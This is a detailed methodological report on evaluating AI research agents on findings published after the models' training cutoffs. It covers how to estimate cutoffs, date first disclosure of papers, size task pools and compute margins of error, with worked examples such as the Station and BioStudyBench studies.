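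The detected date for GPT-OSS-120B doesn't show that OpenAI's date is wrong. The model averaged only 0.72 out of 2 on questions from before September 2023, so it was weak on news even when its data covered the period well. On later questions it averaged 0.19, but these span ten months that OpenAI says the training data covers and more than a year that it doesn't. Occasional lucky guesses could produce that average, and so could patchy knowledge of the first ten months.

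Some changepoints may have little to do with any one model's training. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a limited amount of newer material. But Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2 and two Mistral models also have changepoints in the second half of February 2023. It is unlikely that four companies stopped their main data collection within about a week. A change in the questions, or in the news text available to all four, seems more likely.

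Model size can also affect the estimated cutoff. Gemma 3 4B's only changepoint is in January 2024, four months before the 27B version's last one. A small model retains fewer facts, so its knowledge can appear to end earlier even if its training data doesn't.

Developers also train many models to decline questions about recent events. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of questions even in the period between its two changepoints. Pęzik and colleagues track such refusals, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly.

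### Why an early measured cutoff is not a safe boundary

If an evaluator sets the boundary too late, the test loses findings that the model could not have read, which the evaluator can see because there are fewer tasks. Setting it too early is harder to notice, because the test then includes findings that may have been in the training data and the evaluator can't identify them from the score.

The evaluator therefore needs the latest date from which any relevant material could have entered training, but reliable-knowledge dates, perplexity curves and news questions all estimate when the model's typical knowledge ends. Pęzik and colleagues describe their result as the *earliest* probable cutoff. That is useful to someone who wants up-to-date answers, but a rediscovery test needs the latest one.

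Tests of average knowledge can easily miss a thin tail of later material. Suppose a model knows 5% of the events in the four months after its main drop. *LLMLagBench* has about 120 questions for four months, so the model answers about six correctly and averages 0.1 out of 2. Adding a changepoint at the end of this tail would reduce the sum of squares by at most 120 × 0.1² = 1.2. If the model averaged 1.25 in those months, as Claude Sonnet 4 did before February 2023, the reduction could reach 120 × 1.25² ≈ 188. A penalty high enough to prevent changepoints caused by random variation would probably also prevent one at the end of the tail.

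A tail that thin would add little to an average score, but the findings the model recalls are likely to be the ones people discussed most in the first weeks after publication, and evaluators looking for important results may choose those same findings.

A measured cutoff can still justify moving the boundary later. Grok-4's second changepoint, on 1 January 2025, suggests that its training data included some events from after its stated cutoff of November 2024. An evaluator testing Grok-4 should therefore use only findings published in January 2025 or later. GPT-OSS-120B's early changepoint does not justify accepting findings from before that model's stated cutoff.

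### Choosing a boundary

Evaluators can trust the stated cutoff, add a safety margin to it, use the release date instead, or work back from the release date when no cutoff is available. The table applies each rule to Claude Fable 5.1, with a task set that closes on 30 November 2026.

| Rule | First eligible day | Length of window |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cutoff, read as the end of June | 1 July | 153 days |
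| Stated cutoff plus one month | 1 August | 122 days |
| Release date (1 September) | 2 September | 90 days |
| Release date minus 116 days | 9 May | 206 days |

An evaluator who trusts the stated cutoff date can use every finding published after it. This works only if the date covers all training data, including post-training data.

A margin allows for some error in that date. None of the pages or studies above measures how far post-training material usually runs past a stated cutoff, so the evaluator has to judge how large the margin should be. A one-month margin would remove a fifth of the window here, and it would be too short to correct for using Haiku 4.5's reliable-knowledge date by mistake.

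Choi used GLM-4.7's release date, 22 December 2025, in place of its training cutoff and accepted only papers dated from 1 January 2026. This is conservative because a developer has to finish training a model before releasing it. Choi still had about nine months of papers, but this method can exclude many more usable papers for other models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out 384 days after its cutoff, according to the dates that Chen and colleagues list.

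The evaluator also has to account for the cutoff of every model that could contribute an answer. Choi's system used a second model, GLM-5.1, to help score the hypotheses. GLM-5.1 came out in April 2026, and Choi notes that its training data may have included some of the papers from early 2026. A rediscovery test would have the same problem if the agent could query a newer model.

Chen and colleagues estimated missing cutoffs by subtracting 116 days from the release date. This was the shortest gap between cutoff and release among the three models with both dates known, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it came from Claude Opus 4.8. Using the shortest gap gives the latest cutoff consistent with those three models. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, the estimated cutoff is 22 March 2026.

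Three models are too few to establish a minimum gap, and Claude Fable 5.1 has since had one shorter than 116 days. Its gap is 63 days if its training data ended on 30 June, and 92 days if they ended on 1 June. For Fable 5.1, the 116-day rule would accept findings from 9 May onwards, and up to 53 days of those findings could be in the training data. If Kimi K3 also had a gap of 63 days, its cutoff would be 14 May rather than 22 March.

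The release date is therefore the better choice when a developer publishes no cutoff. If the developer publishes a training-data cutoff, that date plus a margin is a reasonable compromise. An evaluator can also record each finding's date and report a separate score for findings published after the release, although splitting a small set makes both scores less precise.

### Asking the model about individual papers

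An evaluator might try to avoid the uncertainty about dates by asking the model whether it knows each paper. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *IdeaScientist*. They tested their system for proposing research ideas, along with other systems, on machine-learning papers published from 1 January 2026. They gave each of the five underlying models the titles of ten of these papers and asked it to describe their contents. No model recognized a paper in any of the 50 queries.

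The check was needed because four of the five models came out after the boundary. The training data of one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, runs into January 2026, according to Anthropic's help page. The release-date rule would have moved the boundary to 28 May, leaving only three weeks of papers, since Liu and colleagues had collected papers only up to 18 June.

The 50 queries are weaker evidence than they may seem, because each model answered queries about only ten papers. A model that could recognize 26% of the papers would still fail on all ten about one time in 20. If the papers were spread evenly over the period, only about two of the ten would date from January, the month known to overlap with Claude Opus 4.8's training data.

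Failure to recall a paper also doesn't show that the paper was absent from training. The model may have learned the result without connecting it to the title, perhaps from a blog post that never gave the title. Or it may decline to answer because its developer trained it to avoid claims about recent work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect paraphrased memory or memory of a method. Remembering the method alone could be a large advantage, as the example of racial bias in medical predictions showed.

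Such a check would be more informative if the evaluator also asked the same questions about equally prominent papers from well before the cutoff. If the model failed on those too, its failure on the new papers would be little evidence that it hadn't been trained on them. Success is stronger evidence than failure, if the model gives details it couldn't have guessed from the title. Even one such answer is a reason to drop the paper and to suspect others from the same month.

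### When the model changes but its name does not

All of these rules assume that the tested model is the one the developer described. For an open-weight model, the evaluator can keep a copy of the files. Those files can't contain anything published after their release, so Pęzik and colleagues call the release date a hard upper bound. They consider the release date less reliable for a model available only through its developer's servers, because the developer can replace the model or train it further without changing its name.

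Using a model through an intermediary also makes its cutoff less certain. Chen and colleagues tested seven models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many developers, and they warn that the model behind a name there may change. They therefore specify that they tested the models available in July 2026. A later run under the same names might use models with newer training data.

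Some developers put a date in the model's identifier. OpenAI's o3-2025-04-16, for example, refers to one version, which Choi matched to a cutoff of 1 June 2024. A small change in version number can come with a large change in training data. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, that model's training data ends in January 2026, five months before Fable 5.1's, so an evaluator who records only "Claude Fable" can't tell which cutoff applies.

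If the identifier doesn't fix the version, the evaluator can ask the model the same questions about dated news events before and after the test, with web search turned off. New correct answers about recent events would suggest that the model had changed. Unchanged answers would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, since an update might add research papers and little news. If the developer could have updated the model at any time, the evaluator can be sure only that its training data ends no later than the day of the test, so only findings still unpublished on that day are certain to be new to it.

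## When did a finding first become public?

An evaluator also needs to know when the finding first became public, which can be as hard to establish as the cutoff. A machine-learning result may be publicly available as a preprint, a thesis or an anonymous submission for months before it appears in conference proceedings, and a developer could have collected any of these versions as training data.

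### From first disclosure to the proceedings

A team may present early results at a workshop, a small meeting attached to a conference, before the full paper is ready. It may also give a recorded talk, release code or a trained model, or describe the result in a blog or forum post. Many teams also post a preprint. A team then submits the paper to a conference, which decides whether to accept it. Accepted papers are presented at the conference and published in its proceedings. Few findings pass through every step, and the order varies.

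A title alone can reveal a finding. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, required the organizers of its 2025 workshops to post the titles and author names for accepted papers by 5 March, but not the papers themselves. The title "Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models" states that paper's main result.

ICLR also makes its submissions public long before it decides on them. According to its 2026 *Call for Papers*, ICLR hosts papers on the website OpenReview and allows public review and discussion there. Authors' names stay hidden during review. *ICLR 26*, a dataset of OpenReview records, includes a submission that became public on 8 October 2025, two weeks after the deadline.

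| Step | ICLR 2025 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers due | 1 October 2024 | 24 September 2025 |
| Submissions readable | probably October 2024 | about 8 October 2025 |
| Authors and reviewers begin discussion | 13 November 2024 | 11 November 2025 |
| Decisions | 22 January 2025 | 25 January 2026 |
| Conference | 24–28 April 2025 | 23–27 April 2026 |

A submission posted online on 8 October 2025 was readable 109 days before the decision and 197 days before the conference. Probably every paper at the April 2026 conference had been readable since the previous October, but going by the conference date would make them all look new to a model with a January 2026 cutoff, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

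ICLR's current cycle is faster, with a submission deadline of 25 September 2026 and decisions planned for 16 December. If submissions again become public two weeks after the deadline, the accepted papers will have been public for about ten weeks when decisions are announced. They would still be new to a model with a June 2026 cutoff, unless their authors had posted them before the cutoff.

Many journals and some conferences keep submissions private until they accept them, but authors can post a preprint at any time. ICLR also allows preprints, so a finding submitted there first became public on the day its submission opened on OpenReview or earlier.

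### The Station study

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, ran rediscovery tests on three ICLR papers and named both the papers and the models, so readers can check the dates of both. They used Station, a simulated research community of six agents, with three running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. The agents choose their own research directions, run experiments, write papers for an internal archive and read one another's work.

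Du and Chung added two features to keep the agents from switching to easier questions. A supervisor agent holds the others to a chosen direction for at least 60 rounds, and every 50 rounds each agent reviews its own progress. A run lasts 300 rounds, and the agents have no web access. GPT-5.5 then combines the results into a report of about 8,000 words.

The agents received the research question and the experimental set-up of each source paper. The three questions were:

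- Does an agent that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error form internal plans, and how do they guide its moves?
- Do the outputs of a language model have low-rank structure, meaning that a few underlying patterns account for most of their variation?
- How does a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, represent time?

Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the papers' main findings into 11, 12 and 10 sub-discoveries. A sub-discovery counts only if the final report states it and supports it with evidence. GPT-5.5 grades the reports, and its majority verdicts matched those of one of the planning paper's authors on 64 of 66 judgements.

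Du and Chung compared Station with two other systems that had at least as much experiment time as Station's average. In Codex Multiagent-v2, one GPT agent delegates work to others. AI Scientist-v2 searches through a tree of possible experiments. Du and Chung ran it separately with each of the three models.

| Source paper | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 (range across models) |
|---|---|---|---|
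| Planning in a Sokoban agent | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Low-rank structure in language models | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Time in RNNs | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

### Which models could have read which papers

Du and Chung date the planning paper, *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), to April 2025, when the preprint appeared. The research institute FAR.AI dates its page for the paper to 1 April, and the first arXiv version followed a day later. But the paper had gone through ICLR 2025, which took submissions through OpenReview until 1 October 2024. Reviewing began on 14 October, according to the ICLR calendar, so the submission was probably readable that month, about six months before the preprint.

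The difference matters for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose stated cutoff is January 2025. Its training data could include the paper if it first appeared the previous October, but not if it first appeared in April.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) appeared on arXiv in October 2025, the same month that ICLR 2026 submissions became public.

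*Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) does not appear to be on arXiv. But Sharma had already described much of the same work in a student thesis at Imperial College London, *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs*, dated 13 June 2025. Imperial may have put the thesis online later, so the work first became public between 13 June and about 8 October 2025.

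The first paper's preprint appeared six months after its public submission, the second's appeared at about the same time as its submission, and the third apparently never had a preprint. An average lead time between preprint and conference would have misdated at least one of them.

Du and Chung report that their models' documented cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 are at the two ends, and GPT-5.5 is between them.

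| Source paper | First public date | Gemini 3.1 Pro (January 2025) | GPT-5.5 (between the other two) | Claude Opus 4.8 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | probably October 2024 | Could have read it | Could have read it | Could have read it |
| Low-rank structure | by October 2025 | Too late | Uncertain | Could have read it |
| Time in RNNs | June to October 2025 | Too late | Uncertain | Could have read it |

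All three papers fall outside the eligible window for this group of models, which opens in February 2026.

### What the dates do to the scores

Du and Chung acknowledge that they can't rule out exposure, but they give three reasons why it doesn't seem to explain Station's results. The other systems recovered few of the findings, as did the models when asked directly. A remembered finding gets no credit without experimental evidence. Station's agents also matched papers that came out after the cutoffs.

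The AI Scientist-v2 results support the first reason. Each run used a single model, so the models can be compared. The low-rank and RNN papers could have been in Claude Opus 4.8's training data but not in Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Both models recovered 32.4% of the low-rank findings, and Gemini recovered 11.1% of the RNN findings while Claude recovered none. The comparison is small, with three runs for each combination of model and paper, but it gives no sign that Claude benefited from any exposure to the papers.

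Memory could still help more in Station than in AI Scientist-v2. An agent that half-remembers a result must design, repeat and write up the experiments before it gets credit. Station gives it other agents to work with, many rounds of work and a supervisor that discourages changing the subject. AI Scientist-v2 may have been too weak to turn a remembered idea into a supported finding.

GPT-5.5 is one of six agents in Station, but it has disproportionate influence because it writes the code for the experiments, all the self-reviews and the final report. Two of the 11 self-review prompts include the instruction "Recall a human researcher solving a problem similar to the research task". If GPT-5.5 had read the source paper, this instruction would encourage it to use that paper.

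When Du and Chung removed the supervisor and the self-reviews, recovery on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. They attribute the fall to less persistent research, and agents did spend fewer rounds on each project (55.5 instead of 67.0). But the supervisor and self-reviews could also have introduced material remembered from training, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

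The results on the RNN task are evidence against a large effect of memorization. Sharma's thesis describes a region of the network's memory where stored signals don't interfere with one another, and an abrupt change in how the network arranges information as its inputs become sparser. Both are among Station's sub-discoveries for nonlinear RNNs. If Claude had learned them, Station should have had an advantage on that group, but it recovered only 7.4% of it.

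Station's average of 62.7% therefore can't be used to estimate how much it would recover from papers its models could not have read. Its lead over the other systems is more reliable, because they scored far lower while using some of the same models. The dates rule out training on the source paper only for AI Scientist-v2 with Gemini on the two later papers, where it scored 32.4% and 11.1%.

### How a finding can leak without its paper

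Even a correct first public date for the source paper doesn't guarantee that the finding was new. Another text may contain the same idea.

A follow-up paper often gives the earlier result in its first pages. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* came out in December 2025, before Claude Opus 4.8's training cutoff. It builds a theory on low logit rank, which it treats as an observed property of modern language models. (Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each next token.) A model trained on this paper could learn the main answer to Station's low-rank question without reading the original.

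Other researchers may also have found something similar first. A study of another RNN that plays Sokoban, listed on a page of the research programme MATS, found a representation of the network's plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead and influences what it does. This overlaps with several of Station's sub-discoveries, including that the plan covers multiple future steps and that changing it changes the agent's behaviour. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) went further and located the stored moves in particular channels of such a network. An evaluator would have to date these papers as well as the one by Bush and colleagues.

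A dataset can leak a finding too. The *ICLR 26* records include reviews, and reviewers usually begin by summarizing the paper. A developer who removed all the submissions from the training data but kept the reviews would still train the model on many of the results.

The research question can also reveal part of the answer. Station's agents were asked whether language-model outputs "exhibit low-rank structure that can support prediction or generation". The first four of the 12 sub-discoveries concern whether this structure exists. Station recovered all four, and the other systems recovered 86–97% of them. Of the remaining eight, Station recovered 56% on average and the others 3–7%.

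The first four may have been easier anyway, but the question told every system which structure to look for. It also mentioned prediction and generation, but that hint helped little, as Station recovered only 18.5% of the sub-discoveries about those uses.

A question based on a later paper can reveal more of the finding being tested. Suppose one paper shows that accuracy is lowest in the middle of a long input, and a later paper investigates why. An evaluator who uses the later paper's question to test the first finding gives the agent the answer.

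### Two tasks with no hidden paper

Du and Chung also gave Station two exploratory tasks, for which they had chosen no source paper. In both, some of the agents' findings matched preprints from June 2026, about five months after the latest training cutoff.

One task was about subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through unrelated training data. For example, a model with a preference for cats generates lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists develops the same preference. The second model learns through LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to an existing model. The rank of these matrices limits how complex the change can be.

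The agents found that the trait transferred best at intermediate ranks. Nief and colleagues reported the same pattern in one of the June preprints. The agents also found that at rank 128, where transfer had failed, training only the early layers restored it. Du and Chung reported in a follow-up that the model named cats 30.2% of the time when only the early layers were trained and 4.4% when all layers were. They consider this result new.

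The other task was about models that answer questions about images and sometimes describe things that aren't there. The agents halved the output of one component in the last two layers while the model read its prompt. Correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40. Du and Chung then tried the change on 1,000 other examples with four models, and accuracy rose by 0.8 to 12.7 percentage points. Guo and colleagues had described a similar method in the other June preprint.

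These matches are better evidence of independent discovery than the three rediscovery tasks, because the matching papers came out after every model's cutoff. But the agents may still have drawn on earlier ideas. They received a summary of previous work on subliminal learning and a suggestion to study how sensitive it is to training settings, which include LoRA rank. Du and Chung cite a paper by Schrodi and colleagues on how subliminal learning works. That paper appeared at ICLR 2026, so it was probably public in October 2025, before Claude's cutoff. An audit would have to check whether it already contained or implied what the agents found.

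The matches don't give a success rate either. Du and Chung ran each task once, picked interesting findings from the output and compared them with related work. A system that produces many findings has many chances to match some recent paper.

A match also doesn't establish that the finding is correct. In July 2026, Feng showed that the advantage of intermediate ranks disappears if the researcher tunes the learning rate for each rank and uses enough data. Station's agents and Nief's team may have reached the same conclusion because their experiments had the same weakness.

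### How to date a finding

The Station papers show why an evaluator should search for the finding as well as for the paper. A practical procedure has five steps:

1. Write the finding in one sentence and list the paper's unusual terms.
2. Look up the first version of any arXiv preprint and the day any OpenReview record opened to everyone. Include submissions to earlier conferences, since authors may revise a rejected paper and submit it elsewhere.
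3. Search for the title, then for each author together with the unusual terms. Cover other preprint servers, theses, personal and institute pages, code repositories, workshop lists and recorded talks.
4. Search for the finding without the title or authors, to catch rival results and follow-ups.
5. Record the earliest and latest dates on which the finding could have become public. Accept it only if the earliest is after the cutoff.

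Part of this can be automated. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked models to name papers from before a given date. To check the answers, their program ran a Google search to confirm that each paper existed, then took the earliest date it could find on arXiv, the ACM Digital Library and other academic search engines. This is a good start, but it can miss a thesis with a different title or a result presented only in a talk.

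An evaluator also has to know what each paper's date means. Choi generated 103 hypotheses from papers available before 2026 and found that 40 matched a paper dated 2026. Of these, 27 matched an arXiv paper, dated by the day its first version went online. The other 13 matched papers from OpenAlex or the ACL Anthology, which are dated by journal or proceedings publication and may have been public earlier. If only the arXiv matches count, the success rate falls from 38.8% to 26.2%. Choi calls the 26.2% a lower bound because some of the 13 hypotheses might also match an arXiv paper.

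Some records give only a year. Choi's system dated such papers 1 January 2026, so its search of earlier literature could include papers from later that year. This affected 8 of the 103 hypotheses.

When only a paper's publication year is known, the safe default date depends on how the evaluator uses the paper. For a held-out finding, the evaluator should assume the first day of the year, which may reject a usable finding but won't accept one that is too old. For literature that the agent may read, the last day of the year is safer because it keeps out papers that might reveal the answer.

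Retitled papers are harder to find. The titles of Sharma's thesis and the later conference paper share little beyond "representations" or "feature geometry" in RNNs, so comparing titles would probably miss the connection. But Sharma wrote both, the two thesis supervisors became co-authors of the paper, and both works study how networks recall an input after a fixed delay. A search for Sharma's name and "temporal superposition" would be more likely to find the thesis. An author search can't find a submission while its authors are anonymous, which is another reason to search for the finding itself.

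### How many earlier versions does a search miss?

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) estimated how often earlier versions of papers get past an automatic filter. The study tested whether language models could identify a paper's author from its title and abstract, so it needed papers that the models had not seen in training.

Researchers collected about 25,000 papers from many fields, dated from January 2024 to October 2025, and removed those whose titles and abstracts closely matched arXiv preprints from before 2024. They then searched the web by title and author for a random 200 of the remaining papers, and found an earlier public version of one (0.5%).

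The estimate of one paper in 200 is imprecise, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.01% to 2.8%. In a test with 30 findings, the chance that at least one had an earlier version would be 14% at a rate of 0.5% and 57% at a rate of 2.8%.

The true rate could also be higher, because a web search finds only what is still online and indexed. It can miss deleted pages, talks without transcripts, posters, code with no description of the result, and versions with a new title. Gloire and Mitra describe the earlier versions they looked for as "pre-2023", although their arXiv filter ran to the end of 2023. If they meant "pre-2023" literally, the manual search didn't count versions that first appeared during 2023.

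Checking only arXiv would have given the wrong answer for two of Station's three papers. It would have dated the planning paper to April 2025, about six months too late, and found no earlier version of the RNN paper. Even a thorough search for earlier versions of a paper leaves out rival results and follow-ups, which can also reveal the finding.

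## How many recent findings are usable, and how precise is a test built on them?

A finding that became public after the cutoff also has to work as a task. The agent needs access to suitable data or models, and the evaluator must be able to afford the computing for many runs. The result must be specific enough to check and should answer one clear question. It shouldn't be obvious, or a model could give the right answer without doing any research. Few findings meet all these requirements, so a test that uses only new ones is usually small and its scores are imprecise.

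### From 404,019 records to 25 tasks

The fullest account of such a selection comes from biomedicine. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) started with 404,019 records from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The records first became public between July and September 2026, and the eight models tested have stated cutoffs of June 2026 or earlier. Each task gives the agent a research question and names a public data source, and the agent must download and analyse the data.

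| What remained | Records | Share of previous row |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed records from the three months | 404,019 | |
| Studies of existing public data with one checkable claim | 2,131 | 0.5% |
| Studies that passed screening | 35 | 1.6% |
| Studies left after scientific exclusions | 33 | 94% |
| Studies with accessible data | 25 | 76% |

About one record in 16,000 became a task. Li and colleagues first removed reviews, editorials and case reports. For each remaining paper, an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, then checked whether the researchers had collected new data, whether the paper had a single main claim with a number to check, and whether an outsider could get the data.

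The screening that cut 2,131 studies to 35 mostly favoured results that another model couldn't predict from the question alone. It also rated studies on whether two competent analysts with the same file would agree on the direction and statistical significance of the result. Studies with borderline significance got lower ratings, and those with inconsistent reported numbers failed.

Eight of the last 33 studies had inaccessible data, although they had passed the earlier checks for obtainable data. An evaluator who estimates a pool's size from abstracts should therefore expect to lose more findings when building the tasks. Li and colleagues also dropped 95 candidates because their preprints had appeared before the window opened.

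### Machine-learning papers

Wang and colleagues applied similar requirements to machine learning. They searched the 2024 and 2025 proceedings of three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) for terms such as "language model". They then used a language model to select papers that mainly analysed how such models behave, which left about 50 candidates.

Two of the researchers read the candidates and kept 30 papers. Each paper's experiments had to use public datasets and models, and the main experiments had to run within 24 hours on modest hardware, such as one A100 graphics processor, without large-scale training. Each paper also needed a specific, non-trivial finding supported by a figure or table. The final list includes a few papers from outside the three conferences, such as "Lost in the Middle".

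All 30 papers are too old to test a model with a June 2026 cutoff. Test sets are often small even without a date requirement. Wang and colleagues list six other benchmarks for research agents, each with 7 to 23 tasks.

### Research that the filters leave out

*BioStudyBench* has no tasks from clinical trials, laboratory experiments or other studies that mainly collected new data. It also leaves out studies of hospital records and other restricted data, papers on new methods or software, and papers with several main questions. Eight of the 25 tasks use NHANES, a US health survey whose data anyone can download. The answer to 13 tasks is a number, such as the share of US adults with joint pain, and the answer to the other 12 is the direction of an association or trend.

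Some kinds of study rarely pass. In an earlier human review of 320 papers, 7 of the 17 that estimated how common something was from a single survey were suitable, but only 8 of the 55 that looked for associations in survey data were. The other 47 often failed because the answer was too familiar. None of the 29 based on long-running studies of ageing qualified, typically because the researchers had built their own indices or hadn't said which rounds of data they used.

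In machine learning, the filters that Wang and colleagues describe exclude new model designs, training algorithms, benchmarks and pure theory. They also exclude any result that depends on training a large model or on a company's private data. Much of the work that improves the strongest models falls into these categories.

### Estimating the size of the pool

The pool is the set of findings in the eligible window that meet all the other requirements. Its expected size is

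pool = findings per month × months in the window × share that pass

For *BioStudyBench*, this is about 134,700 × 3 × 0.0062% = 25 tasks, or roughly 8 a month. The actual counts were 7 from July, 12 from August and 6 from September.

The machine-learning set yielded 30 tasks from two years, or 1.25 a month. A more thorough search could probably find more. Wang and colleagues have released 60 further papers from other areas of machine learning, though they haven't yet tested agents on them. An evaluator could also use preprints that no conference has accepted.

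The next table applies both yields to three of the windows worked out earlier for Claude Fable 5.1, with a task set that closes on 30 November 2026.

| Start of the window | Days | Tasks at the *BioStudyBench* yield | Tasks at the machine-learning yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the stated cutoff | 153 | 42 | 6 |
| One month later | 122 | 33 | 5 |
| After the release date | 90 | 25 | 4 |

An evaluator can increase any of the three factors, but each increase has a drawback. Covering more fields adds findings but makes the average score harder to interpret. Starting earlier adds months but increases the risk of contamination. Loosening the requirements raises the share of findings that pass, but the added tasks are worse.

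### The margin of error

An evaluator usually wants to know how an agent would do on research questions of a certain kind, not only on the ones in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger set. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the approximate 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 25 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 25), or about 20 percentage points either way. An agent that passes half the tasks could have a true pass rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

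| Tasks | Margin near 50% | Months needed at 8.3 tasks a month | Months needed at 1.25 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 points | 3 | 20 |
| 42 | ±15 points | 5 | 34 |
| 96 | ±10 points | 12 | 77 |
| 384 | ±5 points | 46 | 307 |

A margin of ±10 points would require nearly a year of biomedical papers, or more than six years of machine-learning papers at the lower yield. Before then, developers will probably release models with later cutoffs, which can't be tested on the oldest tasks.

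Real results vary about as much as the formula predicts. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 40 random tasks from the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified and recorded how 129 publicly submitted systems would have scored. The standard deviation was 7.1 points, or a margin of about ±14. The formula gives ±15 for 40 tasks at a 50% pass rate.

The formula is less reliable for small sets, especially near 0% or 100%. If an agent passes all 25 tasks, the formula gives a margin of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data and found that even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 87% to 100% for 25 passes out of 25,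 and from 80% to 99% for 24 out of 25.

### Running the same tasks again

Running each task several times reduces only part of the uncertainty. Miller separates the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs / K) / n

Here *K* is the number of runs per task. More runs shrink the second part but leave the first unchanged, because they add no information about tasks outside the set.

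In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success on a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs of the same task is 1/6. With 25 tasks, the margin changes as follows.

| Runs per task | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±19.6 points |
| 3 | ±14.6 points |
| 10 | ±12.4 points |
| No limit | ±11.3 points |

Running each task three times gives a clearly narrower margin than running it once, but no number of runs gets the margin below 11 points. If a model always passes some tasks and always fails the others, extra runs don't narrow it at all. Treating the 75 results from three runs of 25 tasks as 75 independent tasks would also give about ±11 points, which is too narrow. *evalci (2026)*, a software library for analysing test scores, avoids this mistake by grouping all the runs of each task.

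The ± values that Li and colleagues report instead measure how much a model's score varies when it repeats the same tasks. They ran each model three times on the same 25 tasks, and each ± is the standard deviation of the three pass rates.

In their no-data control, where models answer the questions without data or tools, Qwen3.8 27B scored 24.0% ± 0.0 because it passed exactly six of the 25 tasks each time. But the Wilson interval for six passes out of 25 is about 11% to 43%.

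### Tasks that share a source

The margins above assume independent tasks, but tasks from the same dataset or paper tend to be easy or hard together. Qiu uses a standard correction from survey research, which multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of tasks from each source. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if tasks from the same source are no more alike than others, and 1 if they always have the same result.

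Drawing several problems from the same template can make a test score much less precise. Qiu compared sets of 100 school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, compared with about 0.04 for SWE-bench tasks from the same software project.

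In *BioStudyBench*, eight tasks use NHANES, three use a database of drug side effects and two use US death records. The other 12 each use a different source. Adjusting the formula for these unequal groups gives a margin of ±20.5 points if the correlation is as low as in the software projects, and ±33 points if it is as high as in the mathematics templates.

Many findings from one paper therefore give less information than the same number from different papers. Du and Chung scored Station on 33 sub-discoveries from three papers. If the correlation between findings in the same paper were 0.5, those 33 would give about as much information as 5.5 independent findings.

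### Comparing models on the same tasks

A small set is more useful for comparing models, because every model faces the same easy and hard tasks. Miller recommends calculating the difference between two models' scores on each task, then finding the margin of error for the average difference. This removes the variation in difficulty that the models share.

In the per-task scores that Wang and colleagues published, Claude Code's average F1 was 4.8 points higher than Codex's on the 30 core tasks. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives that difference a margin of ±11.9 points, while pairing them by task reduces it to ±8.5. The paired interval runs from about −4 to 13, so it still doesn't show which agent is better. Reducing the margin to 4.8 points would take about 94 such tasks.

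With pass-or-fail scoring, only tasks that one model passes and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose that on a set of 25 tasks, model A passes six that model B fails, and B passes one that A fails. A leads by five tasks, or 20 percentage points, but if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The smallest lead that would be significant at the 5% level in an exact test is six tasks, or 24 points, and only if B passes nothing that A fails.

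Comparing eight models in pairs takes 28 tests, so at the 5% level an evaluator should expect one or two false differences even if all the models are equally good. The *evalci* library adjusts for the number of pairs, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation (2026)* extends Miller's paired method to test several models together.

### How reliable are new findings?

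A larger set can't correct for wrong reference answers, and new findings are more likely to be wrong because other researchers have had little time to check them. For example, a month after the June 2026 preprint on subliminal learning, Feng contradicted its result with better-tuned training.

Requiring non-obvious results makes this worse, because surprising results are more often false. Suppose studies detect a real effect 80% of the time and report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. If researchers test 100 plausible ideas, 80 of them true, they will report about 64 real effects and 1 false one. If they test 100 surprising ideas, only 10 of them true, they will report about 8 real effects and 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of the reported effects will be false.

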